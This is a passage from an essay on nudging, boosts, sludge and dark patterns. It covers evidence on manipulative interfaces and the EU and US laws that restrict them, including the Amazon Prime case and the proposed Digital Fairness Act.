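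The totals also don't show who loses. In the first column, the default leaves ten people in debt paying into a pension they can't afford, while active choosing with few errors leaves one. If joining cost each of them $400 instead of $300, active choosing would have the higher total even in that column, at $20,400 compared with $20,000 for the default.

The employer can't fill in such a table without knowing how many of his staff the scheme would help, which is the question he started with. He could ask one year's recruits to choose actively, after a clear explanation, and use their choices to set the default for later recruits. This is close to Sunstein's test of what informed, active choosers select. He would learn what most recruits want but not who the exceptions are, so some people would still need to opt out.

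### Boosts

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) propose "boosting" as a rival to nudging. A boost aims to improve people's decision-making skills, which they can then use for their own purposes, whereas a nudge targets a behaviour, such as joining a pension scheme or taking the fruit. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff think nudging underrates people, since it takes their weaknesses as given and works around them. They draw instead on research, including Gigerenzer's on simple rules, which suggests that people can decide well and can learn to do better.

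Their best example concerns medical tests. Suppose a disease affects 1% of people, and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a positive result to 9% of healthy people. Many people greatly overestimate how likely someone who tests positive is to be ill, because they overlook how rare the disease is, much as people overlooked the number of farmers when they judged Steve to be a librarian.

The answer is easier to see in natural frequencies, which state the same facts as counts of people. Of 1,000 people, 10 have the disease, and 9 of them test positive. Of the 990 who don't have it, about 89 also test positive. So only 9 of the roughly 98 people who test positive, or about 9%, have the disease.

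Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff cite studies in which students, patients, doctors and lawyers all reasoned better about such problems when they saw natural frequencies. A leaflet that prints these counts helps only with the test it describes. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff call this a short-term boost and accept that it largely overlaps with informative nudges. A long-term boost teaches people to convert percentages into natural frequencies themselves. In a 2001 study, Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer taught this with a computer tutorial, and people did just as well 15 weeks later. This is good evidence that people retain the skill after the lesson, although years may pass before they need it for a test result of their own.

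A similar habit could protect the surgeon's patient. If he has learned to read "90% survive" as 90 out of 100 people living and 10 dying, the wording that she or any later doctor chooses should influence him less.

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff use this persistence as a rough test for telling nudges from boosts. If people go back to their old behaviour when the intervention ends, it was probably a nudge, and if the new behaviour lasts, it was more likely a boost. They say that a nudge that leaves a habit behind has turned into a boost. This stretches the meaning of "boost", because a diner who reaches for the fruit out of habit hasn't become any better at deciding what to eat.

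Boosts largely avoid the problem of knowing what people want. A statistics teacher doesn't need to know whether a patient would accept an operation, or whether Joe prefers cake. Boosts also need people's cooperation, so their purpose has to be clear, and people who don't share it can decline. Some boosts teach people to nudge themselves, for example by storing tempting food out of reach, and people decide for themselves which foods count as temptations.

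People who can decide for themselves may not do what a health ministry hopes. Bovens objects that a graphic showing the benefits of breast cancer screening in numbers may lead fewer women to attend. Hertwig, Michie and colleagues (2025), in *A reply to Luc Bovens*, answer that the graphic was incomplete because it left out false alarms. They add that women weigh the benefits and harms differently, so nobody should settle that trade-off for them. On this view, lower attendance among well-informed women wouldn't show that the policy had failed. This is more faithful to the phrase "as judged by themselves" than judging the policy by how many women attend.

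The claim that boosts respect autonomy better is therefore persuasive, with some reservations. Somebody still decides which skills to teach, and a course on how to save more implies that people should save more. Boosts also take far more of people's time. An employer with 10,000 staff can change a default by rewording a form, whereas a one-hour course for everyone would take 10,000 hours of staff time. Sunstein's argument that good defaults save people's limited attention counts against taking up so much of it. The time is easier to justify for a skill people will use often, such as reading statistics, than for a form they fill in once.

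Herzog and Hertwig (2024), in *Boosting*, acknowledge that boosts require ability and motivation, so they may be most helpful to the people who need them least. They also warn against blaming individuals for problems they didn't create. But boosts don't always widen inequality. Herzog and Hertwig cite a short course that taught schoolchildren to set goals and plan for obstacles, which narrowed the gap in enrolment in higher education between children from richer and poorer families.

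There is less evidence for boosts in pensions. In 2017 Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff could only sketch one, which combined simple rules for saving with exercises to help people feel closer to their future selves. They didn't claim that it would raise saving more than Save More Tomorrow does. Hertwig and colleagues present boosts as one policy tool among several. A boost could hardly replace the pension default, because Ann would probably miss the course as well as the form. Her employer could look at what her better-informed colleagues chose, but they may differ from her in ways besides knowledge.

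## Governments, sellers and the limits on steering

Ann's government, her employer and an online shop could each sign her up for something by ticking a box on a form in advance. She never reads forms, so the box would work the same way whoever ticked it. If manipulation is wrong only because of how it affects a person's thinking, all three treat her equally badly. But they want different things from her, and the shop may earn more if she chooses badly. It also matters how easily she can leave. She can switch shops in a minute and employers with some effort, but she can hardly switch governments.

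### Unchecked power

Waldron's wish to be made a better chooser is partly a complaint about power. In his 2014 review of Sunstein's work, he was uneasy about a small group of experts who understand everyone's shortcuts and arrange everyone else's options. He compared them to the colonial officials in what the philosopher Bernard Williams called "Government House" utilitarianism, who act on a moral theory they don't disclose to the people they rule.

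Republican philosophers, whose name refers to ancient Rome and not to a political party, have a more exact version of this worry. They hold that people are unfree if they are subject to someone else's unaccountable will, even if that person never harms them. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes, but only because the master allows it. Schmidt and Engelen define power over a person as dominating unless she, or someone acting for her, suitably controls it. Critics fear that nudges give governments this kind of power, because citizens can't control an influence they don't see.

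Schmidt replies that nudges are no harder to spot than most public policies, and easier to understand than the tax code. If a government nudges openly, under rules that citizens can contest, its nudges need not dominate anyone. He adds that supermarkets and fast-food chains already arrange people's surroundings for profit, with less openness and no democratic control. A public nudge that counteracts this commercial influence could leave people less dominated.

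This defeats the claim that nudging must dominate people, because it shows that governments could put nudges under public control, but it doesn't show that they have. Schmidt and Engelen mention a worry that Britain lost some accountability when it partly privatised its nudge unit. The American nudge units left most of their trials unpublished, so the people who received letters in those trials could not contest them. A public register of each nudge, with its purpose and results, would cheaply fix much of this.

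Schmidt's reply helps Ann's employer less, because Ann has no vote over him. In Britain, the law requires employers to enrol most of their staff in a pension and sets the minimum contribution, so an employee who dislikes the default can campaign to change the law. Ann can only hope that her employer will listen.

### What public approval can justify

The public usually approves of government nudges. In *Do Europeans Like Nudges?* (2016), Lucia Reisch and Sunstein surveyed people in six European countries about 15 nudges. Majorities in every country backed most of them, though support was lower in Denmark and Hungary. People were much less keen on subliminal advertising against smoking or a default that took a charitable donation from anyone who did not object. A later survey of eight more countries found even higher approval in China and South Korea, and lower approval in Japan.

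Approval also depends on details of the design. Lemken, Wahnschafft and Eggers (2023), in *Public acceptance of default nudges to promote healthy and sustainable food choices*, analysed answers from 409 Germans, who rated nudges from −3 (full rejection) to +3 (full acceptance). A restaurant that put a vegetarian menu on the table and made guests fetch the menu with meat from the counter scored almost zero, with 22% rejecting the design fully and 20% accepting it fully. A single menu that listed the vegetarian dishes first scored 1.5. People also preferred an online supermarket that offered to fill their cart with climate-friendly food (0.86) to one that filled it without asking (0.03).

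Everyone rated the milder version after the stronger one, so the comparison may explain part of the improvement. Milder versions also did not always do better. For example, asking shoppers at the till whether they would donate to local dairy farmers was no more popular than adding the donation unless they objected.

Results like these are evidence against the claim that officials are imposing values the public doesn't share. They can't show that a nudge is good for any particular person, such as one of the fifth of Germans who rejected the vegetarian menu outright. They also can't settle whether a technique is manipulative, since a majority might be happy to see a minority tricked. Disapproval is more informative, because if most people object to a nudge once they hear it described, the government will struggle to defend it publicly, as Rawls's publicity principle requires.

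### Changing individuals or changing the system

Nudges can be popular and accountable and still be the wrong policy. The behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein, who had both worked on nudges, made this charge in *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2022). "I-frame" policies help individuals behave better within the existing rules, while "s-frame" policies change the system of rules, taxes and prices. Chater and Loewenstein argue that i-frame policies have mostly had disappointing effects, and that they draw attention and support away from s-frame reforms that would do more.

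Much of their evidence is historical. The oil company BP popularised the idea of a personal carbon footprint, which treats climate change as a matter of each household's habits. American drinks and packaging companies funded a campaign against litter while opposing proposed laws to require deposits on bottles. These cases show that companies with a stake in the present system like to talk about individual behaviour, but not that the campaigns changed what governments did or that nudges designed by public officials have the same effect.

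In *Nudging out support for a carbon tax*, David Hagmann, Emily Ho and Loewenstein (2019) reported six experiments, one of them with people involved in policymaking. Support for a carbon tax fell when participants could also choose a nudge that made green energy the default. The researchers could remove this effect by telling people how little the nudge would achieve and by playing down the cost of the tax. The experiments measured opinions, not votes, but they point to a plausible danger and suggest that governments can reduce it by being honest about how much a nudge will achieve.

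Schmidt and Engelen had already answered an earlier version of the charge. They say governments can nudge and reform at the same time, and that nudging still has a role when reform lacks political support. They also argue that nudging draws attention to how food companies design the places where people eat and shop, which is one structural cause of problems such as obesity. Poorer people often have less attention to spare for complicated choices, so better choice architecture may help them most.

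Governments can combine nudges with taxes or regulation, but that doesn't fully answer Chater and Loewenstein, because the carbon tax experiments tested what happens when people are offered both options. Real governments do sometimes combine them. While Sunstein ran the White House office that reviews regulations, the Obama administration redesigned the fuel-economy labels on new cars and also made carmakers meet much stricter fuel-economy standards. In *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2023), Sunstein compares the critics' arguments to the old conservative claims that any reform will achieve nothing, backfire or endanger something more valuable.

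Pensions are a strong case for the critics. Australian employers must pay an amount equal to 12% of most workers' wages into a pension, far more than the 0.6% of income that automatic enrolment adds in the United States. Some of that money probably comes out of wages, and an Australian with expensive debts can't opt out. So getting the larger effect means giving up the freedom of choice that Thaler and Sunstein set out to protect. A government may reasonably choose compulsion, but it should compare the two policies directly instead of settling for automatic enrolment because it is easier to pass.

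### Sludge and dark patterns

Sellers can use the same inertia to keep customers' money. Thaler applied the word "sludge" to friction that makes it harder for people to do what they want or are entitled to do, such as having to claim a refund by mail, which few buyers do. Governments create plenty of sludge too. A benefits office that asks a family three times for the same proof of income will save money when some families give up. Some friction is useful, such as a prompt to confirm that a file should be deleted, so the objection is to friction that works against the person who faces it.

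The designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark pattern" in 2010 for interfaces that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make. Many dark patterns use a shortcut or tendency that other people have put to better use:

| Dark pattern | What the customer sees | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| False countdown | A timer on a special offer, which restarts when it reaches zero | The rule that scarce things are worth having |
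| Invented popularity | "23 people bought this today", when software made up the number | The rule that other people's choices are a good guide |
| Pre-ticked extra | Travel insurance already added to a flight | Inertia, and taking the default as advice |
| Loaded refusal | A button to decline that reads "No, I don't want Free Shipping" | A description that makes refusing feel like a loss |
| Obstructed cancellation | Several pages of offers and warnings before the final button | Putting off whatever takes effort |

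The false countdown and the invented buyers are counterfeit cues, which Cialdini's rule forbids. The rule applies less clearly to obstructed cancellation, because the seller need not give any cue, true or false. Arunesh Mathur and colleagues (2019), in *Dark Patterns at Scale*, used software to search about 11,000 shopping websites and found dark patterns on 1,254 of them. Some sites generated their messages about other buyers at random. The search examined only text, so it probably missed many others.

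In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz measured how well such designs work. Nearly 2,000 American adults answered questions about privacy. The researchers then told them they had been signed up for a data protection plan that was free at first but would later charge them. Participants believed the offer was real. One group could simply accept or decline. A second group saw mild dark patterns, such as a choice between "Accept and continue (recommended)" and "Other options". A third group saw aggressive ones, and anyone who tried to decline had to sit through several screens about identity theft, each with a timer that kept them from skipping ahead.

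| Design | Accepted the plan |
|---|---|
| Plain choice | 11.3% |
| Mild dark patterns | 25.8% |
| Aggressive dark patterns | 41.9% |

Even the mild version of Luguri and Strahilevitz's dark patterns raised acceptance by 14.5 percentage points, about ten times the average effect in the American nudge units' trials. The tasks were very different, but the dark patterns, unlike nudges, also made the way out unpleasant or hard to find. Raising the price did not noticeably reduce acceptance. In a second experiment, with nearly 4,000 people, the most effective techniques were hiding information, asking trick questions and obstructing refusal. A message urging people to act now made no detectable difference. The most effective dark patterns therefore relied little on Cialdini's principles, and a law that banned only false cues would not cover them.

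The mild version more than doubled acceptance without annoying people, while the aggressive version did annoy them. People with less education were more susceptible to the mild version. Sellers who use aggressive tricks may lose customers, but they have little commercial reason to avoid mild ones. Cialdini's advice to boycott and complain won't help customers who never realise they were tricked.

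### Where the law draws lines

Lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have started to forbid some of these designs. In late 2026 the main rules stand as follows:

| Law | Whom it covers | What it forbids | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Online platforms | Interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise distort free and informed decisions | In force; X is challenging its fine in court |
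| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Those who supply or use AI systems | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort decisions and do, or probably will do, significant harm | In force since February 2025 |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act and Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act | Businesses selling in the United States | Deceptive practices, and online subscriptions without clear terms, consent and a simple way to cancel | In force; Amazon is still paying refunds |
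| EU Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 | All traders with an online interface | Interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers | Proposed on 11 November 2026 |

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act applies only to online platforms. It also excludes practices that EU consumer and data protection law already cover, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains. For example, consumer law covers a shop's lie about its stock. According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, the European Commission enforces the Act against the largest platforms and national authorities enforce it against the rest.

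The European Commission's first fine under the Act, in late 2025, was €120 million for the social network X. Of this, €45 million was for the blue checkmark, according to EU Law Radar's *Commission Decision, X (formerly Twitter)*. The mark once showed that the company had confirmed who an account belonged to, but X began selling it to anyone. Readers who trusted it were relying on a cue of authority that no longer meant anything. The Commission accepted X's proposed remedies in July 2026, but X still wants the EU's General Court to annul the fine. In September the US Justice Department applied to support X's case (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

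The AI Act's ban is narrower still. It applies only if a technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot that talked a customer into a $15 subscription would probably fall outside it. The law firm Goodwin (2025) notes that chatbots have few duties under the Act unless they are explicitly manipulative.

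In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) filed a complaint alleging that Amazon had enrolled people in Prime, its subscription for free delivery and other benefits, without their consent and had obstructed those who tried to cancel. Customers could join with one or two clicks, but to cancel they had to get through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. Amazon's staff named the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. The FTC also quoted an employee who called the business of driving subscriptions "a bit of a shady world".

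Amazon settled in September 2025 for a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds to an estimated 35 million customers. It must provide a clear button for declining Prime and let people cancel the same way they joined. Amazon denied wrongdoing and told Axios that it had already made the required changes, some of them years earlier (*Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit*, 2025). By September 2026 it had paid more than $845 million in refunds (Lake, *Amazon is cutting checks to millions of customers*). A court then approved a revised order that covers millions more people, with payments until April 2027.

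Under the revised order, a customer who joined through one of the disputed pages qualifies for a refund only if she used no more than 20 Prime benefits in any 12 months. This is a rough but sensible way to infer what people want, because somebody who pays for free delivery and hardly ever uses it probably didn't mean to buy it.

The planned Digital Fairness Act would go furthest. Article 10 would extend a ban much like the Digital Services Act's to every trader with an online interface. The proposal adds a blacklist of designs that would always count as unfair, and the European Commission could extend the list without new legislation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, repeats a Euronews count of ten entries, including false claims of low stock, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups. A free trial could not become a paid subscription unless the customer actively agreed, so a customer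 who did nothing would not be charged. Fines could reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the member states still have to take positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after the Act enters into force. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE argued in *Digital fairness* (2025) that a new act would duplicate existing law, which needs enforcement more than additions. It has a point about false deadlines, which EU law has forbidden since 2005. But the European Commission's own review of that law, summarised in its *Proposal for a Regulation on promoting fair business-to-consumer commercial practices* (2026), found gaps and legal uncertainties as well as principles worth keeping.

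Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the proposal's power to extend the blacklist but object that it covers only digital practices, so the European Commission could not add a new trick used by door-to-door salespeople. Before the proposal came out, DSA Observatory had called, in *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), for a ban on any design that structurally subjects users to a company's commercial interests at the expense of their autonomy. This is close to the republican objection, but applied to companies instead of governments. Such a ban would be hard to enforce because nearly every shop is designed to serve its owner's interests.

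### Steering that nobody intended

A company can also end up with a manipulative design that nobody meant to create. Suppose an online service uses software to test many versions of its cancellation page, each on 1,000 customers who want to leave. With the plainest version, 400 customers accept a discount and stay. With another, 550 stay, but 150 of them do so only because they couldn't find the last button. The software keeps the second version because more customers stayed, possibly without anyone at the company having looked at the page.

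This is a faster form of the natural selection that Cialdini saw among salespeople. Some accounts define manipulation by a person's intention to trick or mislead, which makes it hard to say who manipulated the 150 customers. Klenk defines manipulation as carelessness about reasons. That definition fits the company, which measured how many people stayed but did not ask why.

Legislators have mostly avoided making liability depend on intent. The Digital Services Act, as quoted by AlgeriaTech News, describes dark patterns as practices that distort people's choices "either on purpose or in effect". Article 10 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would judge interfaces by their likely effects. The AI Act is less consistent, because it refers to "purposefully" manipulative techniques but covers those with either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour. Its preamble adds that the harm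 need not be intended.

It is fair to judge designs by their effects as long as companies can find out what those effects are, and a company that runs such tests is well placed to do so. It could count how many of the customers who stayed ever used the service again, a measure similar to the one used for the Amazon refunds. Once it has seen the results, it can no longer claim that it didn't know. Regulators alleged that Amazon dropped plans for a simpler cancellation process after tests showed that it reduced the number of subscribers, according to Chain Drug Review's *Amazon to pay record FTC settlement*. If that is true, people made that decision, though software may have done the counting.

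### A right not to be manipulated

In his 2025 book *Manipulation*, Sunstein proposes that people have a right not to be manipulated by officials or companies. He thinks this moral right has support from both Kantians, who object to the insult to people's agency, and those who care mainly about welfare. A legal right is more difficult, because a general ban on manipulation may leave honest sellers unsure what they can do, and may also outlaw flattery, courtship and much harmless advertising.

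Sunstein therefore wants the law to begin with the worst practices, especially those that take people's money or time without their real consent, which he had earlier compared to theft. The comparison fits an unwanted Prime subscription well, since the customer loses money without having agreed to it. But the surgeon's patient loses neither money nor time if the operation is the right one, so the comparison fails there and the patient would have to rely on the law of informed consent.

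This approach also explains why Sunstein accepts an approximate definition. He treats manipulation roughly as trickery that fails to respect a person's capacity for reflective choice, and doubts that any short definition will cover every case. A legislature can act against lies, hidden charges and obstructed cancellation first, before philosophers agree about the harder cases. The proposed Digital Fairness Act follows a similar plan, with a loosely worded general ban and a more precise blacklist.

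The loose part is still risky because a company could face a very large fine over a word whose meaning is disputed. Courts gradually clarify words such as "unfair" and "reasonable" by deciding cases, but the first companies they judge will have had little guidance. It would be fairer to keep the heaviest fines for blacklisted designs and for companies that carry on after a warning.

The right Sunstein proposes would also cover a benefits office that asks three times for the same proof of income, at least if it does so to make families give up. Those families lose money they are entitled to, as Amazon's customers did. The EU's consumer laws would not help them, because those laws apply to traders.
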